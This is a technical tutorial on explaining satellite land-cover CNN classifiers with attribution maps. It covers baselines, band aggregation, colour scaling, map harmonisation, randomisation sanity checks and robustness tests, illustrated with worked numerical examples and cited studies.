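Suppose a network has only two classes and gives a tile a probability of 0.6 for pasture and 0.4 for natural grassland. A grass pixel has a gradient of 0.3 for both class scores, while a hedge pixel has a gradient of 0.1 for the pasture score and −0.1 for the natural grassland score. The pasture score map gives the grass 0.3 and the hedge 0.1. The pasture probability map gives the grass 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.3) = 0 and the hedge 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.02) = 0.048. The score map shows what counts as pasture for the network, while the probability map shows what distinguishes pasture from natural grassland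 in this tile. The probability map is probably more useful for a doubtful label, but it can look absurd because it gives the grass in a pasture a value of zero.

When a tile can have several labels, the network usually converts each score S to a probability p separately, and the gradient of the probability is p × (1 − p) × ∂S/∂x_i. Because p × (1 − p) is the same for every pixel, a plain gradient or Grad-CAM map looks the same for the score as for the probability once the software scales the colours.

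The choice between probabilities and scores matters for occlusion, which measures finite changes. In the farmland example of Klotz and colleagues, the black rectangle raised the probability from 0.90 to 0.99. If the network used the standard logistic formula, the underlying score rose from about 2.2 to 4.6. The same increase from a score of 0 would have raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.92. Occlusion maps of probabilities therefore understate effects in tiles that the model classifies with great confidence, and scores are easier to compare between tiles.

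### The layer and the size of a cell

By default, Grad-CAM uses the last grid of features before the output. For photographs, this grid typically has 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2026, *Attribution Upsampling should Redistribute, Not Interpolate*). For a 120-pixel Sentinel-2 tile in a standard ResNet, it has only 4 by 4 cells, each 30 pixels (300 m) across and covering 9 hectares. A farmyard of 80 by 80 m fills about 7% of a cell. If that cell is bright, the map can't show whether the farmyard or the pasture around it is responsible.

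Smoothing hides this by spreading attribution beyond the original cell. Suppose a 300 m cell in the middle of the grid has a value of 1 and all the cells around it are 0. With bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge the grid, the value is 1 at the cell's centre and falls linearly to 0 at the centres of the neighbouring cells. This widens the bright patch from 300 m to 600 m. Along each axis, 75% of the attribution stays inside the cell, so over both axes only 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% does. The other 44% now lies over ground where the grid value was 0.

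Buono and colleagues prove that any interpolation reaching across cell boundaries fails to preserve each cell's total. They propose dividing that total among segments of the image, with more going to segments that matter more to the prediction. Their tests use photographs and artificial shapes, and they are promoting their own method. On a 4 by 4 grid, nearly all the visible detail would come from the segments and their scores rather than from Grad-CAM. Drawing the 16 cells as flat squares is less attractive but does not suggest detail that Grad-CAM never produced.

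An analyst who wants smaller cells can compute the map from an earlier layer, but the map will be less class-specific. In ResNet-50 the preceding grids have 8, 15 and 30 cells per side, so the cells are 150, 80 and 40 m wide. *Recognizing protected and anthropogenic patterns in landscapes using interpretable machine learning* (Stomberg, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2023) shows Grad-CAM at several depths for one Sentinel-2 scene, and at the input it picks up only low-level features. Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients also loses information at earlier layers, so HiResCAM is a better choice there.

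Methods without a layer setting can be just as coarse as Grad-CAM. Klotz and colleagues ran occlusion with a window of 50 by 50 pixels, which is 500 m across on a Sentinel-2 tile. They ran LIME with 15 superpixels averaging 960 pixels each, slightly larger than one Grad-CAM cell.

Another option is to change the network so that a deep layer keeps the full resolution. Stomberg's doctoral thesis, *Improving Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications to Land Cover Mapping* (2026), introduces such a network, called UH-Net. The 2023 study by Stomberg and colleagues had already used the same idea. In that study, a modified U-Net shrinks the image, enlarges it again, and produces a grid of the original size with three activations per pixel. A small second part, the head, turns this grid into a score. Attribution methods only have to work backwards through the head, which has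 about 0.2 million weights, compared with 1.8 million in the U-Net.

This requires training a new network, so it cannot explain a ResNet already in use. Even with a fine grid, the evidence may not be precisely located, because each position also draws on its surroundings. In the test scenes of Stomberg and colleagues, some roads appeared much wider than they are and others were missing. The head also has to stay small. When they replaced it with an 18-layer ResNet, the attributions for pixels with similar activations were much less consistently positive or negative.

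### The baseline value

Occlusion, LIME, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all need a value to represent an absent feature. The most common choice is 0, which means black if reflectance runs from 0 to 1, but average brightness if the analyst has subtracted each band's mean. A paper that reports "baseline 0" without describing the preprocessing has not fully described its maps.

The near-infrared-minus-red filter from the first section, which gave 0.40 over grass and 0 over water, shows how much the baseline matters. An attribution relative to a baseline is the filter's response to the pixel minus its response to the baseline. The values below for the mean and the forest pixel are invented but realistic.

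| Baseline (near infrared, red) | Response to baseline | Attribution of grass | Attribution of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Mean of the dataset (0.25, 0.08) | 0.17 | +0.23 | −0.17 |
| Forest pixel from another tile (0.33, 0.03) | 0.30 | +0.10 | −0.30 |

All three rows are correct, but they make different comparisons. Water is neutral compared with black, but counts against vegetation compared with average land. A black baseline therefore won't show an analyst how a lake helped keep a tile from being classified as pasture.

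A black baseline is out-of-distribution in the near infrared. Some archives do store zeros where clouds or the edge of the satellite's track left no data. Zeros are in-distribution for a network trained on many such tiles, but it may have learned to associate them with cloudy regions. The mean is closer to the training data, and Klotz and colleagues recommend it for removal tests, where the same problem arises. However, a mean baseline is a uniform colour with no texture.

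Values borrowed from another patch look more natural. *Illusion of Explainability* (Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), a study of crop classification with Sentinel-2, includes a baseline that replaces one band with the same band from another randomly chosen patch. The new values are typical of that band but no longer fit the other bands. A pixel might combine the near infrared of a lake with the red of a meadow. Borrowing all the bands together avoids such impossible spectra but fills the gap with another land cover, as in the forest row of the table. Blurring, which works for objects in photographs, barely changes a uniform field.

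A generative network can produce a more natural comparison. *Leveraging Activation Maximization and Generative Adversarial Training to Recognize and Explain Patterns* (2023) trained one to make two altered versions of a satellite image, one with the patterns of protected natural areas enhanced and one with them suppressed. The map is the average absolute difference between the two versions. In one example, the classifier's score was 0.91 for the original, 0.96 for the enhanced version and 0.84 for the suppressed one. No part of the image turns black, but the suppressed version still scores 0.84, so the map reflects only modest changes to a confident classification and leaves most of the score unexplained. The map also depends on what the generative network has learned, so that network needs to be checked too.

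No baseline is neutral for land cover. If a claim about a tile holds with both band means and borrowed pixels as the baseline, it doesn't depend on which of the two was used. If a field's attribution changes from positive to negative between them, the map's caption should include the baseline.

### Combining the bands

Klotz and colleagues add up each pixel's attribution values across bands to get one value per pixel. A signed sum preserves the completeness of Integrated Gradients, but it also lets positive and negative values cancel. If a pixel gets +0.3 from shortwave infrared and −0.3 from near infrared, the sum is 0, as if the network had ignored the pixel.

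Adding absolute values gives 0.6 for the same pixel, which shows that the pixel mattered. But the analyst can no longer tell evidence for a class from evidence against it, and random noise in ten bands adds up instead of cancelling. A signed map is better for finding the areas that supported a label, and a map of absolute values for finding all the areas the network responded to.

Tahiliani and colleagues found that how they averaged attributions also changed which band appeared most important. They averaged one network's attributions over seven crop classes. The top band was B07 (in the red edge, between red and near infrared) with signed averages, B08 (the main near-infrared band) with averages of absolute values, and B04 (red) when they first scaled each class to the same range.

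The instability is partly due to how similar the bands are. In the study's data, three combinations of the ten bands accounted for 98.4% of the spectral variance. When two bands carry nearly the same signal, a network can use either, so the division of credit between them means little. Summing the attributions within three groups (visible, red edge with near infrared, and shortwave infrared) gives three maps that are less sensitive to this division and still give the analyst more information than a single total.

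The 20 m bands need one more step. Each measurement is copied to four pixels on the 10 m grid, and the gradients at those pixels can differ. The effect of changing the measurement is the sum of the four gradients, so adding up each block of 2 by 2 pixels gives the correct attribution and removes a fine pattern with no physical meaning. Grad-CAM doesn't need these steps because the network has already mixed the bands before the final grid, but for the same reason a Grad-CAM map contains no information about individual bands.

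### Scaling the colours

When software scales a map to its highest value, a single outlier can darken everything else. If a metal roof scores 1.0 and no other pixel exceeds 0.05, the fields look irrelevant. In their 2023 study, Stomberg and colleagues set the ends of the colour scale at the 99.9th percentile of the absolute values. On a tile of 14,400 pixels, this would clip about 14 pixels, enough to stop a small roof from setting the scale. If the map has negative values, a scale with a neutral colour at zero distinguishes them from weak positive ones.

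Scaling each map separately makes its pattern easy to see but prevents comparisons of brightness between maps. A shared scale allows those comparisons for the same class in two tiles. For two classes in one tile, a shared scale can mislead because LRP divides a fixed total of relevance among the pixels, so classes that cover more area look fainter. In the scene of farmland and urban land that Klotz and colleagues mapped, the two classes had similar scores, but relevance peaked at 0.02 for farmland pixels and 0.18 for urban pixels.

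Equal scores would produce this ratio of nine if the farmland covered nine times as many pixels as the urban land. For example, a total of 14.4 averages 0.0011 per pixel over 12,960 pixels of farmland and 0.01 per pixel over 1,440 pixels of urban land. But the caption of the published maps labels 0.02 as normalised and 0.18 as unnormalised, so the true ratio in that scene is uncertain.

The same thing happens with Integrated Gradients, because of completeness. It also happens with Grad-CAM, even on an ordinary ResNet, because the cell values add up to the score minus a constant before the software removes the negatives and rescales. To compare classes of different sizes, an analyst can add up the attribution over each region instead of comparing pixel brightness, but this requires a reference map or another outline of the regions. In the example, both regions total 14.4.

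### Why correct methods disagree

Even with all these settings fixed, different methods produce different maps, often because they measure different things. In the harbour example from the previous section, both methods work correctly, but Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to the water, while occlusion attributes the whole score to each of the water and the quays. Occlusion does this because removing either one lowers the score to 0.

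Tahiliani and colleagues measured the disagreement for crops. They trained a network on Sentinel-2 time series from PASTIS, a set of 2,433 patches of French farmland, and ranked the ten bands for each of seven crops with three methods. Occlusion blanked one band at a time. Shapley sampling added the bands in many random orders and averaged the effect of each. GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients, used real pixels from the training data as baselines. They compared the rankings by rank correlation:

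| Methods | Original bands | After removing the correlation between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling and occlusion | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| GradientSHAP and occlusion | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| GradientSHAP and Shapley sampling | 0.09 | 0.57 |

In the right-hand column, the network received ten uncorrelated mixtures of the bands instead of the bands themselves. Tahiliani and colleagues conclude that the correlation between bands causes most of the disagreement, which fits the large jumps in the lower two rows. But GradientSHAP also differed in its baselines and use of absolute values, which may explain why it still agrees less with the other methods in the right-hand column.

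These rankings are of bands. The broadest study of pixel attributions for land cover is *Building consistency in explanations* (Stomberg, Reißner and colleagues, 2025). They compared nine attribution methods on three CNNs and two satellite datasets and found that the methods often gave different results. Grad-CAM's attributions followed the network's internal features closely, while other gradient methods produced a lot of noise. To address this, they propose harmonising the maps by giving similar features similar attributions wherever they occur.

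### Harmonising the maps

A large scene makes the need for this easy to see. In their 2023 study, Stomberg and colleagues cut a scene into four tiles and computed Grad-CAM for each. The same kind of land was intense in one tile and pale in the next, because its attribution depended on what else the tile contained. That study sets out an earlier version of the harmonisation procedure, which works as follows:

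1. Run every training tile through the trained network up to the full-resolution layer. Each pixel is now described by three activations between −1 and 1, which can serve as coordinates in a cube. The 19,123 training tiles of 256 by 256 pixels give about 1.25 billion such points.
2. Compute an attribution map for every training tile with the chosen method, so that each point also has an attribution.
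3. Divide the cube into 8,000 small cubes with sides of 0.1. Pixels in the same small cube have similar activations and so represent similar features.
4. In each small cube, average the attributions within each tile, and then average these results over the tiles. The outcome is a lookup table with one attribution per small cube.
5. For a new tile, compute only the activations and look up the attribution of each pixel. Mask pixels whose activations were rare in the training data, because the table is unreliable there.

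The two averages in step 4 prevent one tile from dominating. Suppose 1,000 pixels from one tile fall into a small cube with an attribution of 2 each, and 10 pixels from another tile fall into it with −1 each. The average over all the pixels is 1.97, while the average of the two tile averages is 0.5.

With this procedure, Grad-CAM and two forms of occlusion produced similar tables. The usual form of occlusion covered square patches. The other, designed for the study, switched off all pixels with similar activations at once, wherever they were in the tile. This avoids covering part of a lake and part of a village together, and it removes much of the redundancy that makes ordinary occlusion fail on large fields.

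The 2025 study found that harmonisation raised the Pearson correlation between the maps of different methods by 0.18 and the micro F1 score by 12%, averaged over all its datasets, networks and methods. F1 combines the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the class with the share of the class's pixels that the map highlights, and "micro" means that all classes are pooled. Stomberg and colleagues computed it against known segmentations of the images. Whether a correlation gain of 0.18 makes the methods nearly interchangeable depends on the starting correlation. It would if the correlation rose from 0.7 to 0.88, but a rise from 0.2 to 0.38 would leave the methods in serious disagreement.

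### Mapping naturalness in Fennoscandia

Stomberg and colleagues developed the method for naturalness, a class with no clear technical definition. In 2023 they therefore trained their network to distinguish protected areas from areas shaped by people in Norway, Sweden and Finland. The dataset has 7,003 protected and 16,916 anthropogenic Sentinel-2 tiles. To train the network on intermediate cases, they pasted strips of one tile into another and adjusted the target score in proportion. On unmixed test tiles, the network misclassified 1 of 1,712 anthropogenic areas and 3 of 692 protected ones.

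The network gives one score from 0 (anthropogenic) to 1 (protected), so its Grad-CAM maps keep the negative values that the standard version removes. Positive values mark patterns typical of protected land, and negative values mark patterns typical of human use. The maps clearly marked villages, farmland and large forest clearings as anthropogenic, along with forests in northern Finland where trees stand in planted rows. They did not show most power lines. Wetlands almost always had positive values, including some brown fields that were actually peat production areas.

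In the peat fields, the harmonised map may be entirely faithful to the network and still mislead an analyst looking for untouched wetland. If the network has learned to treat wet brown ground as a sign of protected land, the map correctly shows what the network relied on, even though the fields are not untouched wetland. Masking rare activations cannot help, because the fields evidently resembled common wetland too closely for the mask to remove them.

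One check in the 2023 study is weaker than it looks. Urban fabric and arable land in the CORINE inventory received almost entirely negative attributions, but Stomberg and colleagues had used the same CORINE classes to choose the anthropogenic areas, so these classes hardly occurred in the protected tiles. The result confirms that the network learned the distinction it was given, but not that this distinction is naturalness, because protection is a legal status and land can be natural without it.

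In the 2026 thesis, Stomberg used UH-Net and harmonised attributions to produce large-scale maps of naturalness in Fennoscandia and how it changed from 2018 to 2024. This task nearly requires harmonisation. Without it, a forest could appear to lose naturalness between two years just because something else in the tile had changed. *Confident Naturalness Explanation (CNE)* (2023), which covers the same region, treats heatmap-based methods as potentially subjective. It instead uses the coefficients of a logistic regression to rate whole patterns from 0 to 1, with an estimate of uncertainty.

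### What agreement between methods is worth

Part of the gain of 0.18 comes from the harmonisation procedure itself and is not evidence that harmonised maps are more faithful. After harmonisation, a pixel's attribution depends only on its activations. Two methods applied to the same network therefore use the same activation map and can differ only in the lookup tables that convert activations to attributions.

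Averaging also reduces random noise, which raises the correlation whether the methods are right or wrong. Suppose the attributions of two methods have a common part with a variance of 1, and each method adds independent noise with a variance of 3. Their correlation is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging over 100 tiles reduces the variance of the noise to 0.03 and raises the correlation to 1/1.03 = 0.97. The calculation is the same whether the common part is what the network used or an error that both methods share. For example, two methods with a black baseline can both treat a lake as neutral when it lowered the pasture score compared with ordinary land. Harmonisation would make the two methods agree more closely without correcting this error.

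The procedure does not guarantee the gain in F1 in the same way, and the gain counts in favour of harmonisation. But F1 measures how well a map agrees with a segmentation, which is a measure of plausibility. If a network recognises pastures by their farm buildings, a faithful map will highlight the buildings and get a low F1 score.

Harmonisation can also make errors in single images harder to find. Stomberg and colleagues state in the 2023 study that they average the model's behaviour over the training data and do not explain its behaviour for single images. Suppose a few greenhouses usually have little effect on the pasture score, but in one tile they change the predicted class. The ordinary Grad-CAM map might show this, but the harmonised map still gives the greenhouses their usual low value. An analyst who maps a region over several years can accept that, but for a single suspicious tile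 the original map is worth keeping beside the harmonised one.

Tahiliani and colleagues tested whether agreement between methods can be relied on. On average over the crops, all three of their methods ranked red-edge and shortwave infrared bands highly, as crop researchers would expect. They then trained new networks on only the five highest or only the five lowest bands in the Shapley ranking. The networks trained on the lowest bands did slightly better, scoring 0.905 against 0.889 for overlap between predicted and true crop areas, where 1 is perfect.

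Then they repeated the experiment with a second network, trained with the same code, settings and random seed. This network reached a different solution with the same accuracy because of small differences in how the graphics processor carried out the calculations. Its top five bands differed from the first network's by only one, and this time the top five did better, with 0.905 against 0.898. With all 18 crop classes in the dataset, the difference was not statistically significant.

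The retraining experiment shows that agreement between several methods on which bands matter does not establish that the task needs those bands. It does not test whether the rankings are faithful to the original network, which may depend on a band that a newly trained network could replace with a neighbouring one. The Shapley and occlusion rankings passed removal tests on the original networks. The experiment covers one type of network and one dataset, and the differences in accuracy are small. Still, an analyst who plans to draw conclusions about the land or the sensor should compute the maps for at least two separately trained networks.

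Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they have different weaknesses. In the crop study, occlusion and Shapley sampling agreed most closely, with a correlation of 0.78, partly because both replaced bands with zeros and measured the change in class probability. HiResCAM uses no baseline value, and occlusion with band means uses no gradients. If these two methods highlight the same field in the same tile, a shared flaw is a less likely explanation, provided the analyst first averages both maps over the same 300 m cells.

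## Testing whether the map depends on the trained model

Two attribution methods can agree because both trace the visible structures in a tile. A randomisation test can reveal this. If a network with random weights gives nearly the same map as the trained one, the map cannot be showing what the network learned about land cover.

### The original randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this idea into a standard test. They used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but no satellite data. The main version, cascading randomisation, works as follows:

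1. Compute the map for one image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. In Inception v3, a large network for photographs, this took 17 steps.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

They also ran a version that randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights everywhere else.

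The maps were compared using rank correlation, once with signed values and once with absolute values. They were also compared using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which looks at brightness and pattern in small windows, and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Both gave nearly the same map with a fully random network as with the trained one. But the results depended on the measure used to compare maps, and by SSIM, Grad-CAM scored about as badly on the photographs as the two methods that failed.

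Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the absolute values in the maps kept a high rank correlation with the originals. The correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The signs, which mark parts of the image as counting for or against the class, had become arbitrary.

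Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps strongly resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network. One reason is that multiplying by the input carries edges into the map even when the gradients are random. If these gradients have the same average size everywhere, a grass pixel at 0.45 in the near infrared gets attributions that are on average 22.5 times as large as those of a water pixel at 0.02. The map then shows the lake with a crisp shoreline even though the network has learned nothing.

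Convolution is another reason. In a uniform field, the same hidden units are active at every position, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At a field boundary, different units become active and the gradient changes. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a network with a single convolutional layer and suggested that deeper networks may behave similarly.

A second test used a new network, trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from the original network's if they explain learned classes. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. This test requires training a second network, so an analyst who only wants to check a map will usually prefer to randomise the weights.

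### Why the verdicts did not hold

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images had distorted the results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and one with random weights may both respond to the digit. A faithful method would then give similar maps for both and fail the test.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a correct map has to differ from the map of an untrained network. In one, they combined two photographs in each image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes. They fine-tuned an 18-layer ResNet to an accuracy of about 77%. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed this test. They show example maps instead of similarity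 scores, but one clear example is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to training.

For land cover, the test is more informative on mixed tiles. If a tile contains only forest, even a faithful map may look much the same before and after randomisation, as with the digit. A tile with pasture on one side and a village on the other is more like the pair of photographs.

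The results also vary between kinds of data. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) applied cascading randomisation to an Inception v3 network trained on medical images. Grad-CAM changed a great deal, but the plain gradient did not, even though it had passed the test on photographs with the same type of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that the amount of change differs between networks and concludes that every combination of network and method needs its own test. A pass on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a method will pass on a ten-band Sentinel-2 classifier.

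Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in the similarity measure. One factor in SSIM compares the patterns of maps A and B within a window:

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. If the covariance is 0.5, the factor is 1.01/2.01 = 0.50. Two unrelated maps of random noise have a covariance of 0, so the factor is 0.01/2.01 = 0.005. Since low similarity counts as success, a method that drew fresh noise every time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the measure favours methods that use them directly.

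Randomising from the output downwards causes a different problem, because it can leave much of the network's behaviour intact. A ResNet has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, carrying activations past the random weights. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer in a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated with the old ones. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had changed little.

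Networks without skip connections also preserve some of the original pattern. Suppose one activation is ten times as strong as another and the next layer has random weights. If the stronger activation contributes positively, the weaker one has only about a 3% chance of contributing more, according to the paper's formula. Places that strongly activated the trained lower layers therefore tend to stay bright in the map.

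Binder and colleagues looked for these problems because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did poorly under randomisation, but they clearly beat the gradient methods when the researchers blurred the highlighted patches of 1,000 photographs and measured the drop in the score. Several members of the team had helped to develop LRP, and blurring patches has its own weaknesses, but their argument about noise follows from the formula and doesn't depend on the blurring experiment. They recommend using the randomisation test only to establish whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

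### The revised test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, randomises the network from the input upwards and averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the random one. The averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient methods, which made them look worse, and hardly affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18, so noise explains only part of the difference.

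Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's attribution values into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of pixels in each bin. The score is the relative rise in entropy:

(entropy of the random network's map − entropy of the trained network's map) / entropy of the trained network's map

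Suppose 90% of the pixels on the trained network's map fall in one bin and 10% in another. The map's entropy is then 0.33, using natural logarithms. If the random network's map splits the pixels equally between the two bins, its entropy is 0.69 and the score is about 1.1. A higher score is better, assuming a random network should give a less informative map.

The histogram does not record where values are on the map. If randomisation moved a bright patch from the pasture to the village without changing its size or brightness, the score would be 0, as if the map had not changed. Hedström and colleagues also warn that the number of bins and the size of the objects can affect the result. Both matter for land cover, where a class may fill a whole tile or just a corner. Klotz and colleagues nevertheless include the efficient version in their tests of maps for satellite scenes.

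Under the new test, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on photographs and small images, reversing the 2018 result. Every method's maps changed somewhat under randomisation, so all the methods passed if the test is treated as yes-or-no. But in some settings, a map of random numbers ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or ε-LRP. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests by how they responded to minor and severe disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the new versions between 0.53 and 0.74. This improvement is too small to justify choosing an attribution method by its test score alone.

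The failure of guided backpropagation is therefore less clear than it seemed in 2018, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attributions, still uses it as the example of a failed sanity check. The method cannot show evidence against a class, which remains a good reason to avoid it.

For a land-cover ResNet, the safest form of the test randomises all the weights, keeps the signs of the attributions and uses tiles with several land covers. Repeating the test with a few different sets of random weights shows whether one set gave an unusual result. The Quantus software can randomise layers from the top, from the bottom or one at a time, as *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) describes. If the map for a mixed tile barely changes when all the weights are randomised, the analyst should not use it to explain the classifier.

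### Whether maps for different classes differ

A companion test, Random Logit, does not alter the trained network, so it evaluates the attribution method on a model that would be used in practice. The test requires little computation: it produces one map for the predicted class and another for a randomly chosen class, then measures their similarity. High similarity is a bad sign, because a map for "Pastures" that looks the same as the map for "Urban fabric" explains neither label.

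*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why many methods that modify the backward pass do badly on this test. Some of these methods, including one form of LRP, pass only positive contributions down through the layers. The differences between classes then shrink with every layer until the maps converge on the same pattern.

A small invented network shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. "Pastures" starts with 27 units of relevance on the left, and "Urban fabric" starts with 27 on the right:

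| Layers passed | "Pastures" (left, right) | "Urban fabric" (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27, 0 | 0, 27 |
| 1 | 18, 9 | 9, 18 |
| 2 | 15, 12 | 12, 15 |
| 3 | 14, 13 | 13, 14 |

After three layers, the two maps are nearly identical, although they started with nothing in common. The layers near the output, where the classes differ most, have almost no effect on the final pattern. An ordinary backward pass carries negative as well as positive values, which can keep the classes apart. With factors of 2 and −1 instead of two thirds and one third, starting values of (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (14, −13) and (−13, 14) after three layers. Sixt and colleagues report that methods which use the ordinary gradient or treat the network as a black box do not converge this way, though they may have other faults.

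*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favourably, arguing that they represent the input information the network used, not a score for each input. Even if this is right, an analyst could not read a farmyard's brightness on such a map as its contribution to the pasture score.

Similar maps for different classes can also be correct. The score maps for pasture and natural grassland, for example, should overlap on the grass. Klotz and colleagues warn that a shared class can dominate the maps for both the target class and the others. If there are only two classes and their probabilities add up to 1, taking absolute values makes their gradient maps identical. Anything that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so the gradients differ only in sign. The fairest comparison for a land-cover classifier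 uses signed score maps for two visibly different classes in the same tile, such as "Pastures" and "Urban fabric".

### Robustness to offsets, haze and season

One measure of robustness, the local Lipschitz estimate, tries many small changes to the input and reports the largest value of this ratio:

size of the change in the map / size of the change in the input

Lower values mean greater robustness. The ratio indicates a fault in the method only if the network responded in nearly the same way to both inputs.

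In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input value and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel it. The original and adjusted networks therefore gave exactly the same outputs.

In the earlier example, the water score has a gradient of −5 in the near infrared. Adding 0.1 to the inputs changes gradient times input from −0.1 to −0.6 for the water pixel and from −2.25 to −2.75 for the grass pixel. The grass attribution was 22.5 times as strong as the water attribution before the shift and is only 4.6 times as strong after it, although the network makes the same classification for the same reasons. The plain gradient is still −5. Integrated Gradients changes if its baseline stays at 0, but not if the baseline also moves to 0.1.

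Since January 2022, the values in Sentinel-2 files have included such an offset, equal to 0.1 in reflectance, so that very dark pixels don't need negative numbers. Zero in these files therefore stands for an impossible reflectance of −0.1.

Ordinary image changes are a more practical test. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation*, tested maps on photographs altered by changes such as recolouring, rotation and translation. The map should stay the same after recolouring and rotate with the image after rotation. They found that the maps were typically less robust than the classifications, even when the training had included such changes. Guided backpropagation and some combinations of LRP rules were among the more stable methods. For guided backpropagation, stability is weak evidence that the map explains the classification, since a map that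 mainly follows the outlines in an image will remain stable as long as the outlines do.

Satellite images have natural changes of their own, and each requires a different comparison:

- Thin haze brightens the visible bands, especially blue, and has little effect in the shortwave infrared. If the score holds steady, the map should too.
- Seasons alter the land itself. A network may recognise a field by its crop in June and by its ploughed soil in October, and a faithful map should then change.
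- Speckle is a grainy noise in radar images that varies from one pass of the satellite to the next. The map should not follow the individual grains.
- Misregistration means that two images of the same place do not line up exactly. The map should move by the same distance as the image.

Misregistration is the easiest to simulate. The analyst can shift a tile by one pixel, compute the map, shift the map back and compare it with the original, ignoring the edge where new land has entered. On a Grad-CAM map with 300 m cells, a 10 m shift should make almost no difference. In all four cases, the analyst should check that the label is unchanged and that the class score has stayed about the same. If haze hides a farmyard and the network has to rely on the fields, a changed map may be correct.

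People can also deliberately alter an image or a network so that the map changes and the prediction does not.

### Conflicting scores in climate data

In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) measured several properties of the same attribution maps. Their data were simulated global temperature maps from 1920 to 2080, not satellite images. They trained a small CNN and a multi-layer perceptron, which connects every input to every unit of its first layer, to recognise the decade of each temperature map.

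They converted each result into a skill score, where 0 means no better than a random map and 1 is perfect. For measures whose best value is 0, the formula is:

skill = 1 − (score of the method / score of the random map)

All the methods seemed robust on the perceptron, with skill between 0.85 and 0.93, so robustness was almost no help in choosing among them. Robustness varied much more on the CNN.

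Different methods scored best on faithfulness and on randomisation. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP with its basic rule were the most faithful on the perceptron, with skill up to 0.6 in tests that replaced pixels and measured the effect on the prediction. They scored worse on randomisation, which the researchers tested by disturbing the weights. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad had better randomisation scores but were less faithful. The results on the CNN were broadly similar.

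This partly follows from what the methods calculate. Multiplying by the input gives a contribution, which is what the pixel tests measure, but it also adds a temperature pattern to the map that stays the same however the weights change. Noise may also have helped the gradient methods in the randomisation test. Bommer and colleagues scored that test with rank correlation, which random noise also lowers, and they describe climate data as having a low signal-to-noise ratio. Their results therefore don't show that a faithful map must do badly under randomisation.

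Scores were lower when comparing classes, with skill between 0.1 and 0.58 on the perceptron. Bommer and colleagues attribute this to the classes, since neighbouring decades have similar temperatures and a network may use the same regions to recognise both. Pasture and natural grassland pose the same problem for a land-cover classifier. For their own task, Bommer and colleagues chose LRP with the basic rule and suggested adding a method such as SmoothGrad to show other aspects of the decision.

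### What a pass establishes

A faithful map of a trained classifier has to depend on the learned weights, because the weights determine how the classifier uses the image. Depending on the weights is not enough, however, and neither is being stable. Three deliberately useless maps show how the tests can go wrong:

| Map | Changes with random weights? | Differs between classes? | Stable under small input changes? |
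|---|---|---|---|
| Output of an edge detector | No | No | Mostly |
| Fresh random noise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faithful map, mirrored left to right | Yes | Yes | As stable as the original |

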